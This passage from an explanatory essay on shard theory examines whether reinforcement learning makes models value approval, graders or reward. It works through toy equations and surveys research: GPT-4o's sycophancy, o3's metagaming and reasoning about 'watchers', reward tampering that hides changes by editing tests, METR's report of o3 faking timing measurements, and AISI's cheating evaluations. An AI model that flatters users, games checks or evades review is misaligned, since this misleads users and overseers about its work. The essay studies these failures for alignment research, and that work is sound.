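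Since 1/g(x) = 2 + eˣ + e⁻ˣ, both have exact solutions when the weights start at zero:

s + sinh s = (1 − ε)t and d + sinh d = εt,

where sinh x = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2. For large x, sinh x is close to eˣ/2 and much larger than x itself, so late in training eˢ/eᵈ approaches (1 − ε)/ε. The weight on welfare is half of s − d and therefore approaches ½ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is ½ln 19, or about 1.47, when ε = 0.05. It rises slightly above this first, to about 1.68, and then falls back. The weight on approval grows without limit, though more and more slowly.

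| Training t | Weight on approval | Weight on welfare | Probability of giving a pleasing but harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 51% |
| 10 | 1.44 | 1.19 | 56% |
| 100 | 3.53 | 1.66 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 6.03 | 1.52 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 8.37 | 1.48 | 99.9% |

Wentworth's main point holds in this model. Although it understands welfare perfectly and the labels are right 95% of the time, with enough training it almost always does what pleases the user when pleasing and helping conflict. Pope's mixture of values also survives, since the weight on welfare never returns to zero, but it rarely shows in the model's behaviour when the two concepts conflict. In a later situation where the user's approval isn't at stake (A = 0), the model gives a good answer about 81% of the time and a harmful one about 19%.

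Approval takes over much more slowly than in Wentworth's exponential account. Late in training, the odds that the model follows approval in a disagreement are about 2εt, so they grow in proportion to the number of disagreements it has encountered. This is closer to what Turner expected, although approval still takes over eventually.

The model also supports Wentworth's narrower claim about simple patterns. Suppose the rival concept captures only a share q of the labelling errors and otherwise agrees with welfare. The equation for d becomes d + sinh d = qεt, so a rival that captures half the errors gains control in the same way but takes twice as long. If none of the model's concepts captures any of the errors, welfare has no rival, and the errors only slow its growth to 1 − 2ε times the rate with perfect labels. Turner's claim that a few mistakes do little damage is correct for errors of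 this kind.

### What a head start is worth

Now suppose that the model begins with a concept of welfare and acquires its concept of approval only later, as Turner's AI has a concept of diamonds before it has one of the labelling process. While welfare is the only concept available, its weight grows at the rate (1 − 2ε)g(w_W). After a head start of length T, the weight satisfies

w_W + sinh w_W = (1 − 2ε)T/2.

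When the approval concept arrives with a weight of zero, d is equal to −w_W, so welfare decides the disagreements. From then on d + sinh d rises at the rate ε, as before, and approval takes over when d reaches zero. The time this takes is the starting deficit divided by ε:

(1 − 2ε)T/(2ε).

When the two concepts disagree, welfare therefore continues to determine the model's answers for (1 − 2ε)/(2ε) times as long as its head start lasted. This is 9 times as long at 5% disagreement and 49 times as long at 1%. With a head start of 100 units at 5% disagreement, the weight on welfare reaches about 4.4, and the model at first gives the pleasing but harmful answer in only 1.2% of disagreements. That share is still only 2.6% 450 units after the head start ends, but it then climbs faster and passes 50% at 900 units.

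The order of learning matters a great deal for any fixed amount of training, but its effect disappears in the limit, because the weight on welfare eventually returns to 1.47 with or without a head start. This path dependence could give developers a long period in which the intended concept is in control, far more than the ideal Bayesian reasoner would allow, but it can't make that control permanent.

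Strong activity has a similar effect. Because activity affects both a concept's contribution to a decision and the growth of its weight, a concept that is half as active initially gains influence only a quarter as fast. If both concepts are available from the start but approval is half as active as welfare, welfare determines the choice when the two conflict until t is well past 500. With equal activity, approval leads from the first step. Foster's label under the diamond could therefore help considerably, provided that training also stops in time.

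A reinforcement learner learns only from the actions it tries, which gives limited protection to a model that cares about welfare. Such a model rarely gives pleasing but harmful answers, so training rarely reinforces them. But when the helpful answer is unwelcome, the model gives it nearly every time and nearly always loses reward. Each loss changes the weights only a little, because the model was almost certain to give that answer, but the losses are frequent. In the calculation, the two kinds of disagreement between pleasing and helping contribute equally to the takeover.

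The two-concept model leaves out much of what Turner and Demski were arguing about. Its concepts are fixed, but a deep network also strengthens the concepts its decisions already use, which would probably increase a head start. Demski questions whether there would be a head start at all, because a network whose features barely change during training would have both concepts available from the beginning. Real rewards also depend on many concepts at once, and training on samples is noisier than the model's exact gradient ascent.

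The disagreements also occur at a fixed rate, whatever the model does, but a more sophisticated agent might change that rate. One commenter on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* described two possible sequences. In the first, the AI comes to value diamonds, then learns how the developers make mistakes and exploits those mistakes, and the extra rewards gradually change its values. In the second, the AI already endorses its love of diamonds when it learns about the mistakes, and it leaves them alone because it foresees that exploiting them would change its values. Cutting disagreements from 5% to 1% in this way would extend welfare's control from 9 times its head start to 49 times.

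Wentworth thought this second order was possible but unlikely, because an AI would need very advanced abilities to manage its own training and would pick up patterns in the labels long before that. The commenter answered that pretraining on human text would already have taught the AI about addiction, and that protecting its values would mostly mean carrying on as before. The outcome depends on which ability comes first, and neither of them had evidence to settle that.

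### How long to keep training

If a good value can lose control through further training, developers might try to stop before that happens. Byrnes examines this idea in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). He considers a future AI built somewhat like the brain, with separate learning algorithms for its knowledge and its desires. The AI needs to keep learning about the world to be very useful, but its developers could limit changes to its desires.

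Byrnes uses the word "over-sculpting" for letting reward shape an AI's desires too much. The desires then fit even the errors in the reward function, which leads to specification gaming. An AI rewarded for positive human feedback might, for example, kidnap people's families to force them to give it. Too little shaping, or "under-sculpting", leads to path dependence, because the AI keeps whichever desires it happened to have when the changes stopped. These may depend on quirks of the training environment or even on the random numbers used to set up the network. Byrnes regards this as a fairly minor problem, since developers could still make reasonable guesses about the outcome.

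The most obvious remedy is early stopping, which here means turning off changes to the AI's desires after a set time. Statisticians use early stopping when a model learns a simple and correct pattern first and starts fitting noise later. Wentworth described a similar hope in 2020, that an AI might learn a simple concept of human values rather than a more complicated account of how people collected its training data. Byrnes doubts that the intended concept is always simpler. "Don't be misleading" and "don't get caught being misleading" both require the AI to understand what another person believes. He expects an AI to learn the second rule first, because people show their annoyance when they catch someone misleading them. In that case the AI's desires are wrong from the first update, so there is no good time to stop.

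The two-concept calculation gives the same answer. If approval and welfare are equally available and equally active, approval leads from the start, and stopping early only makes its lead smaller. If welfare has a head start of 100 units, the developers could stop at any time in the next 900 and leave welfare in control. Before relying on early stopping, they would need to know which concept the model learned first and roughly how often the labels are wrong, and neither is easy to find out.

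Byrnes thinks it is more promising to block particular changes in particular situations. Some people do this when they refuse to try cigarettes because they don't want to start wanting them. He also suggests that human compassion works this way. In his account, the brain learns to recognize other people and react to their suffering when they are physically present. When they are absent, it still applies what it has learned but doesn't revise it. Most people therefore don't learn to betray absent friends, even though they could often do so without being caught. An AI rewarded only for its visible behaviour has no such protection. Each time it gains by breaking a rule undetected, reward strengthens its desire to do it again.

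Protecting a desire from further change leads to a problem Byrnes calls concept extrapolation, which he considers the major danger of under-sculpting. In the calculation, W is by definition the user's true welfare. A real concept of welfare or "human flourishing" is a loose bundle of associations, which can conflict in unfamiliar situations. For example, helping an unhappy religious fundamentalist lose their faith fits some of what people mean by flourishing and conflicts with the rest. A person deciding whether to do this would think about it from several angles and notice how they felt about each. Byrnes argues that an AI without human social instincts would have no comparable feelings to guide it, so it could extend the concept in ways that people would find blatantly wrong.

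A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* was less convinced that innate instincts matter so much. Current models such as Claude Opus can already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions they must have picked up from human writing and later training. The commenter argued that people also get much of their morality from culture. For most of history, almost nobody objected to slavery, even though many people saw slaves suffer every day.

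## Approval and reward as things a model can come to value

In the two-concept model, the user's welfare had one rival, approval, which also determined the reward. Real training can involve three rivals: the user's approval, passing the check, and the reward number. Passing the check means satisfying whatever scores the output, such as a set of software tests or another model acting as a grader. The reward number is the signal that the training algorithm uses to update the model. These three can differ from one another, and training can fail to distinguish them from each other or from the user's welfare.

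A good answer usually helps the user, pleases them, satisfies the grader and produces a high reward, so a model that valued any one of these outcomes would give it. The outcomes have to conflict before the model's behaviour can show which one it values. The table gives an example of a conflict between each neighbouring pair, for a model that helps someone write software.

| Situation | One option | The other option |
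|---|---|---|
| The user is proud of a design that will lose customers' data | Explain the fault (the user's good) | Praise the design and build it (approval) |
| The user likes explicit loops, but the grader gives compact code a higher score | Write loops (approval) | Write compact code (passing the check) |
| The file holding the score is stuck at zero, and the model has time either to finish the code or to edit the file | Finish the code and pass the tests (passing the check) | Edit the file and fail the tests (the reward number) |

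A choice like this is informative only if the model believes the situation is real, and even then it may have more than one explanation. A model might praise the design to be liked, or because it expects that encouragement will keep a beginner programming.

Researchers don't always draw all of these distinctions. Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, has studied what he and his colleagues call reward-seeking. He explained in an online discussion that he was distinguishing models that think about the grading process and optimize for it from models that merely act in ways that earn reward. He wasn't distinguishing models that reason about what the grader wants from models that reason about what number is in a particular memory location. Evidence of reward-seeking in this sense is evidence that a model is trying to pass the check, but it doesn't show whether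 the model also values the number.

### Wanting to be liked

When a friend praises one of Turner's essays, even deserved praise can teach him to want approval, because he is thinking about approval when he feels good. He tries instead to reinforce specific habits of thought that improve his essays whether or not anyone praises them. For example, Turner remembers Pope saying that stimulating one's own reward circuitry always makes one want more of it. Turner noticed that he was confused and stopped to ask whether this was true.

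In Turner's example, the atheist Alice's conversion serves both Rick's happiness and his liking for her, so we can't tell from it which she values more. She would have to choose between the two if Rick were about to make a serious mistake and would resent hearing about it.

Her story also illustrates how a wish for approval can get around a person's other values. On Turner's account, the shards concerned with Rick in effect hide the plan's purpose behind reasons compatible with those values, such as that she can always leave if she notices herself being persuaded. Turner calls the result value drift, which he defines as a substantial change in the balance of power among the shards active in everyday situations.

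One commenter proposed a version with no hidden plan. Alice's mind produces fragments of possible plans, such as sitting close to Rick in church, and any fragment that clashes badly with one of her values drops out. Together, the surviving fragments amount to going to church. This filtering produces what looks like rationalization. Turner was not persuaded but had no definite objection. The commenter's version would apply more easily to an AI, because it doesn't require one part of the system to deceive another. A model that valued honesty could drift towards flattery by repeatedly choosing, from several honest answers, the one the user would most enjoy.

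In April 2025, OpenAI gave users' approval more influence over GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and described the model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, reported that besides flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

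OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and user approval. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, its account can't show how much of the effect came from the buttons.

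OpenAI's tests had given little warning. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought the behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy to weigh against the good results, and it released the update. The user trial relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, which mostly measure approval and so were poorly suited to detecting a model that pleased people at their own expense. In its first account, OpenAI proposed giving more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should penalize flattery only if users eventually recognize and regret it.

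The episode fits the two-concept calculation, in which approval gains influence over the model whenever it conflicts with the user's welfare and training rewards approval. It is weaker evidence about what GPT-4o came to value, because training might have given the model a general concern for being liked or only a collection of agreeable habits, such as opening with praise.

Sycophancy also varies by subject. The AI blogger Simon Willison quotes figures that Anthropic published in 2026 on people who asked its model Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Shard theory would predict this pattern if rewards for agreeing had come mainly in conversations about these two subjects. It could equally arise because these subjects offer fewer plain facts with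 which to contradict someone.

### Turner's case against reward as a goal

In 2022, many alignment researchers expected powerful AIs to pursue the reward number itself. Turner thought this expectation rested on a confusion about what reward does. In his example, a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The AI is representing rubbish and bins as it does this, so each press strengthens its tendency to tidy up. It later discovers what the button does and could press it itself, but by then its decisions depend on rubbish, and pressing the button doesn't put any rubbish in a bin.

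Turner responded to the suggestion that the AI might think about reward from the start. He said that if the room happened to be blue, the AI could also start out thinking that tidying leads to blue walls, and that nobody worries about that. He also argued that an AI that cared about tidying would have a reason not to press the button, because it could foresee that pressing it would make it care about pressing buttons, and less rubbish would then reach the bin.

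Turner argued that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for wanting reward. He was answering people who claimed that because training selects for high reward, it must produce agents that want reward. If an AI gets its reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking reward, the goal and red things equally. This reply is sound as long as the match is perfect. When the labels contain errors, the two-concept calculation favours whichever concept fits the rewards best, and no concept can fit them better than the concept of reward. Turner's argument then depends on the AI not having that concept, or not using it, during training.

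He expected intelligent agents to have weak, secondary values about reward, as he thinks many people do. He also pointed out that if someone thinks about how rewarding pizza will be and then eats it, the experience strengthens their desire for reward.

### What pretraining changed

A language model learns about reward, reinforcement learning and AIs that seek reward during pretraining, before any reinforcement, so Turner's argument from timing doesn't apply to it. In 2022 he was thinking mostly about robots, and mentioned that he hadn't analysed the effect of reinforcement learning on a pretrained language model. By 2025 he had withdrawn the argument. He now accepts that, by shard theory's own reasoning, reinforcement can strengthen shards that seek reward.

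Turner gives two other reasons why he now finds reward optimization more likely than he once did. A model may have learned the stereotype that clever AIs always seek reward, and may conform to it because it sees itself as a clever AI. He also thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a model prioritize reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

Pretraining gives a model the concept of reward, but reinforcement can bind values to that concept only if it is active when the model makes rewarded decisions. In the small learner's terms, pretraining allows the activity of "reward" to be above zero, and how far above zero depends on how much the model thinks about its grader while it works.

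A network can also learn to follow reward without any pretraining. The critic who pointed out that model-free training can produce planners illustrated this with two small networks that repeatedly choose between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. The first network has no input. It learns to pull the left lever, and if the reward moves to the right lever, it keeps pulling the left one until further training slowly changes its habit. The second network has a memory and receives a record of its past rewards. When the reward moves, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches, without any change to its parameters, because during training it learned to work out from its past rewards which lever to pull.

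This second network tracks the reward number because its designers give it that number as an input. A language model ordinarily doesn't receive the number while writing an answer, so to track reward similarly it would have to predict what the grader will favour. Passing the grader's check is therefore a more natural target for it than the number.

### Reward optimizers and specification gaming

Turner still predicts that reinforcement learning won't spontaneously turn a system into a reward optimizer, which he defines as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. An agent can meet this definition without explicitly representing reward. Specification gaming, by contrast, is passing a check in an unintended way, as when a model hard-codes a test's expected outputs instead of writing a program that computes them. People often call both "reward hacking",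 and Turner thinks the shared name is why many readers took the cheating of recent models as a refutation of his essay. He thinks almost everything observed so far is specification gaming.

He claims that the definition of reward doesn't make it a trained system's goal, and that in realistic settings a reward function works as a schedule of reinforcement rather than representing a goal. Neither claim depends on how models turn out. He also makes the empirical claim that systems trained by reinforcement won't primarily optimize the reward signal, and he has published two predictions that could prove it wrong.

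For the first prediction to fail, someone must publish a credible demonstration of a system that meets three conditions:

- Given a clear choice, it takes an increase in the reward signal without completing the task, rather than completing the task without the increase, more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks.
- The behaviour comes from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward or training on examples of doing so.
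- The system tries to influence the signal itself, for instance by altering the reward function or deceiving the process that assigns reward.

The second prediction fails only if there is also evidence that the behaviour didn't come from what the model had read about AI. Researchers might find the same behaviour in a model trained on no text about AI, find that it persists after they reliably suppress the stereotype of the badly behaved AI, or credibly trace it to reinforcement alone.

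The condition about influencing the signal may be hard to apply. Deceiving the process that assigns reward counts towards it, but finding an unintended way to complete the task doesn't. A program that passes its tests without working correctly could fit either description.

Turner's main evidence is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues gradually led a Claude model towards modifying its own reward function. Turner says it did so 8 times in 33,000 trials. The paper reports 45 times in 32,768, including 7 in which the model also altered the tests to hide the change. The higher figure is still only about 0.14%, so the result supports him. But this result is only about tampering, and a model could choose ordinary actions because they bring reward without ever tampering. Turner acknowledges that nobody has a reliable test for whether a model does this.

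A commenter on his later essay suggested why tampering is rare. An AI would come to like changing the number only if it could do so during training, and that would be very difficult in a well-built training system. If the commenter is right, passing the check and getting a high number almost never conflict while the model is learning, so the rewards give it no reason to prefer the number.

What a model writes about its own motives doesn't settle the matter either. Turner considers a model that writes about doing something "to get higher reward". The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating how AIs talk in its training texts, or seeking reward as a means to something else. The sentence counts against his 2022 claim only if the model values reward for its own sake.

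### Models that reason about their graders

Studies from 2026 show that some models think about how they will be scored. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) defines "metagaming" as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario in the prompt. The study examined OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, using checkpoints (copies saved during training) from a period of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. Metagaming became more common during this period, both in alignment tests and in hard engineering tasks. In at least one environment, it rose steadily while the total length of the reasoning hardly changed.

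In a scenario where the model had to submit answers to a safety board, it wrote about how to maximize its "final reward" and added that "we only care about grade for this conversation". It used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably, so its vocabulary, at least, didn't distinguish passing the check from the reward number. It also increasingly wrote of "watchers" and a "scoreboard".

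Schoen and Nitishinskaya also report that successful cheating remained very rare in the training environments. If the model reasoned about graders there as it did in the tests, the successes that followed this reasoning were mostly legitimate. Shard theory predicts that these successes would still strengthen the reasoning, because it was active when the rewards came.

These findings are also relevant to Pope's reply to Wentworth that learners rarely discover the hidden causes of their rewards. A language model has read about graders, so it doesn't have to discover its own unaided, and o3 used the idea of a grader constantly.

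In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, the prompt gives the model an instruction and a hint that a different answer, an odd number, will earn reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one. It didn't follow the hint when the researchers labelled the field "cost" or "loss", but it increasingly did when the label was "score" or "grade". It also decoded hints written in a notoriously unreadable programming language. Warnings that following the hint would be misaligned, or that a human would review the model's reasoning, reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it. In some cases, the model reasoned its way to the conclusion that the threat of review was a bluff.

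However, a model can reason about a grader without this affecting what it does. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what models believed about their graders and measured the effect on the models' behaviour. They generated thousands of documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts, describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described only what each authority wants, not how AIs behave, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

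The experiment had to set the two authorities against each other, because in early trials with one authority at a time, models inferred that if the grader liked something, the users or the company probably did too. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt also caused problems, because models could recognize the test. One model said it would side with the users because graders would reward that.

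In one experiment, a model promises a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. One copy of the late o3 checkpoint learned from its documents that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. It broke the promise 87% of the time, while a copy that learned the reverse broke it 9% of the time. For copies of the early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%.

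Højmark and colleagues generally compare such rates by their log-odds. If R₁ is the rate of promise-breaking when the grader wants completion, and R₂ the rate when the grader wants honesty, the gap is

Δ = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂)).

The gap is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. Swapping the two preferences roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by about 68 later. If the model had been following the leadership, the gap would have been negative.

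The same pattern appeared in morally unimportant choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership or a fictional European law during training. Choices between two authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little, so the trend can't be just a growing readiness to obey any authority the documents mention. On two of the four main evaluations, though, the rise was small or uncertain.

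Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained by reinforcement until they cheated by editing their tests. The one based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The one based on Kimi K2.5 shifted by an average of 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The documents didn't mention the exploits these models had learned, which suggests that training on particular exploits had made them more responsive to graders in general.

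An earlier experiment, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), used similar documents to give language models beliefs about what reward models rate highly. A reward model scores answers during training on human feedback. The language models generalized from these beliefs and behaved accordingly.

Some evidence also comes from inside the networks. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to exploit. This difference grew during training, as did the model's unspoken reasoning about graders. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. This is close to shard theory's condition for binding, since the concept of the grader was active and helped steer decisions that earned reward.

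The late checkpoint appears to pursue passing the check over what its developers want, but none of this amounts to reward optimization in Turner's sense. Breaking the promise both completes the task and satisfies the grader, so the model never has the option of getting reward without completing the task, and it doesn't try to alter its score. The result is also limited because it comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and because the extra training on documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs.

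Researchers disagree about whether the model pursued the check because it valued reward for its own sake or as a means, which are two of Turner's four readings. A commenter on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* thought that taking such obvious bait suggested a model that simply wanted reward in the current episode, because a model with longer-term plans would avoid revealing itself. One of the experimenters replied that the model had received no safety training yet and had little reason to think that revealing itself would have bad consequences for it. The disagreement couldn't be settled from the transcripts, because the model's reasoning was so convoluted that almost any interpretation would fit.

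It is also uncertain how widely such findings apply. METR, an independent evaluator, detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. Yet one writer who uses the model almost every day reports never having seen it cheat, and suspects that models behave differently when a task resembles a graded exercise. Others say that cheating is fairly common in their ordinary coding work. Højmark and colleagues accept that reward-seeking depends on context and treat it as a property of a model in a particular range of situations. Shard theory treats values the same way. A model could have a strong shard for satisfying graders that is active mainly in tasks like those it was rewarded for.

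Safety training had mixed effects on how often o3 engaged in metagaming. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the late checkpoint with the released model. On a coding task that was impossible to complete honestly, the share of samples containing metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. On a test where the model learned that a high score would block its deployment, the share rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. In a scenario that tempted the model to falsify records, the share fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had acquired better reasons for behaving well in that scenario or had learned not to write about graders.

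## Systems that represent one goal and act on another

To show that a system knows about one goal but acts on another, researchers have to measure its knowledge and its motivation separately, because an agent that ignores a coin may never have learned to recognize coins. In small game-playing networks, they can look for the concept directly. With language models, they have more often asked the model what it understood and compared its answer with what it did.

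### The agent that ran past the coin

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and other hazards to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on randomly generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places within reach, the agents still avoided the hazards skilfully, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded.

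The rewards contained no mistakes. In training, the agent reached the coin and the end at the same time, so the rewards couldn't favour either goal. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn a proxy when it is simpler than the intended goal or gives more frequent guidance. Under shard theory, another reason would be that an agent can represent "further right" at every step, while the coin comes into view only near the end.

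Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made these failures much rarer, and more variation helped further. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of each level, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. The two-concept calculation favours the designers' intended goal here, because the coin fits every reward and the right-hand end doesn't. If the game behaved like that calculation, with the two concepts equally active and disagreeing 2% of the time, the coin would overtake a rival within the training run only if the rival's head start was shorter than about 4% of the run.

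None of this shows that the agents recognized the coin. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence that such a network can. It describes a network trained on the ordinary game, with a feature in one of its middle layers that responded to coins, alongside others for enemies, saws and walls. At one point the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, and its estimate of its chance of finishing the level jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step. The coin feature therefore affected the network's predictions, at least in levels like those it had trained on.

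Langosco's team later tested this same network on levels with moved coins, and it ran past them too. This is the closest CoinRun comes to demonstrating knowing without caring, but on the altered levels the team couldn't find a feature that picked out coins regardless of their surroundings. The network may have learned something closer to "coin beside the end wall" than "coin". Its coin feature may also have responded more weakly in unfamiliar places, or responded normally but had less influence on its actions. The altered levels also came from a slightly different version of the game, which could have disrupted the network's behavior for reasons unrelated to the coin.

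Langosco and colleagues also studied the critic, the part of the network that predicts future reward, in their own agents. Across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the prediction, but the agent being at the end of the level raised it a great deal. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and each time kept moving right through it, even though the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall. The predicted reward therefore didn't determine where the agent went.

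The evidence that the coin didn't motivate these agents is stronger. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could reflect greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues likewise found that their agents missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have attracted them slightly.

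*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) applies a formal test of intention, which asks whether an agent would change its behaviour if the outcome were guaranteed. An agent that ran to the end to get the coin would have no reason to go there once the coin was certain. The standard agent still goes, so by this test it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with varied coin positions changes course and passes. The test helps separate outcomes an agent aims at from those it merely brings about, but an agent could fail it whether or not it has a concept of a coin.

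### Cheese and the top-right corner

Later researchers found and changed the representation of the goal in a second network from Langosco's team. The team had trained this network to find cheese in mazes, always placing the cheese in the five-by-five area at the top right. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network often went to the corner instead. Some variation in training helped less here than in CoinRun. When the team trained with the cheese anywhere within a larger region around the corner, the network still relied on location until that region was quite large.

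In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, including Turner, studied about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square. Always guessing that the network would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that used three distances, including the distance from that square to the cheese, was right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the network's choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps to reach it. They concluded that seeing the cheese nearby activates the network's pursuit of it, much as seeing an Oreo activates the wish to eat one.

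To find out whether the network represented the cheese, the researchers looked at a layer about halfway through. It contains 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. In 11 of these channels, the active part of the grid matched the cheese's location as it changed.

A network can carry information without using it, so the researchers also tested whether these channels affected its choices. They ran the network on one maze while replacing the activity in the 11 channels with activity recorded in a second maze. The most likely move at the parting square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese, and more weakly through other features of the maze.

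In another test, Mini and colleagues set one of the layer's 32,768 numbers, in a single channel, to a high value. The network often went to the corresponding part of the maze as if the cheese were there. The edit worked less well for places far from the usual route to the corner. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit, so the network probably has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that the researchers didn't find.

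This network represents the cheese's location and is drawn to it, but sometimes the corner attracts it more. It would be wrong to say the network knows about the cheese but doesn't care, because its concept of the cheese influences its choice even when the corner's pull is stronger.

In the small learner, an outvoted concept is hard to tell apart from an idle one by behaviour alone. If the corner has a pull of 3 units and a fully active cheese concept has a weight of 1, the network chooses the cheese over the corner with probability σ(1 − 3), or 12%. If the cheese concept has a weight of zero, the probability is σ(−3), or 5%. Both networks usually choose the corner. Without the corner's pull, the first would choose the cheese 73% of the time and the second 50%. Researchers can therefore distinguish an outvoted concept from an idle one by weakening its rival, or by editing the concept itself,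 as Mini and colleagues did.

### Asking a model about its own shortcut

The simplest way to measure what a language model knows is to ask it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. o3's program searched the running software for the answer the scoring code had already computed, and returned that instead of doing the calculation. It also disabled a step needed to measure its running time, which made it look almost infinitely fast. METR then asked o3 ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

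Earlier cases of specification gaming didn't show this gap between knowledge and motivation. METR mentions an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent couldn't have known that it was cheating, because it had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant the game to be played. o3 was able to recognize its cheating, at least in this case, but the ten answers all concern one plan, and on some other tasks o3 reliably judged that its cheating was what the user wanted.

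METR tested whether different instructions would change o3's behavior by adding them to the prompt of another task and running each version 20 times. Asking o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, had almost no effect, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt said the work would help scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of the 20 runs. METR concedes that o3 probably noticed that this scenario was contrived, and that it might act differently if it believed the stakes were real.

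The setting mattered much more than these instructions. An earlier version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs across METR's large collection of mostly software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on a smaller set of AI research tasks, and on one of these o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that the research tasks may have primed o3 to think of cheating because it could read the whole scoring function. This fits the idea of an influence that is active only in some contexts, although the research tasks may just have been harder.

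METR compared the models with the people who attempt its tasks, who have a reason to cheat because they can earn more by scoring higher. It knew of only one person who had cheated the way the models did. But people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and METR occasionally saw them do that.

A further problem with asking afterwards is that the question itself activates the model's concept of the user's intention. According to the policy-gradient account, binding depends on which concepts were active when the model chose its plan. o3's answer shows that it could recognize the shortcut as unwanted, but doesn't show that it represented the shortcut as unwanted when it chose to take it.

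Reasoning written before the action gives better evidence on this point. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied tests in which models must find a hidden string by breaking into simulated computer systems while staying within set limits. Every model AISI examined sometimes tried to cheat. In some runs, a model explicitly considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. If the written reasoning reflected what the model was computing, the concept of cheating was active in those runs but didn't decide the outcome.

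These runs weren't typical of what AISI observed. Models often wrote nothing about their cheating as they did it, and when asked later, they called it wrong less than half the time. AISI thinks some may have misunderstood the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes quotations in which GPT-5.6 Sol raises concerns about a forbidden action and carries it out anyway, and others in which Claude Mythos Preview recognizes the rules but makes exceptions it regards as acceptable. GPT-5.6 Sol's behavior is much closer to knowing without caring, since Claude Mythos Preview may give weight to the rules but have talked itself out of applying them.

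### Right answers and rewarded answers

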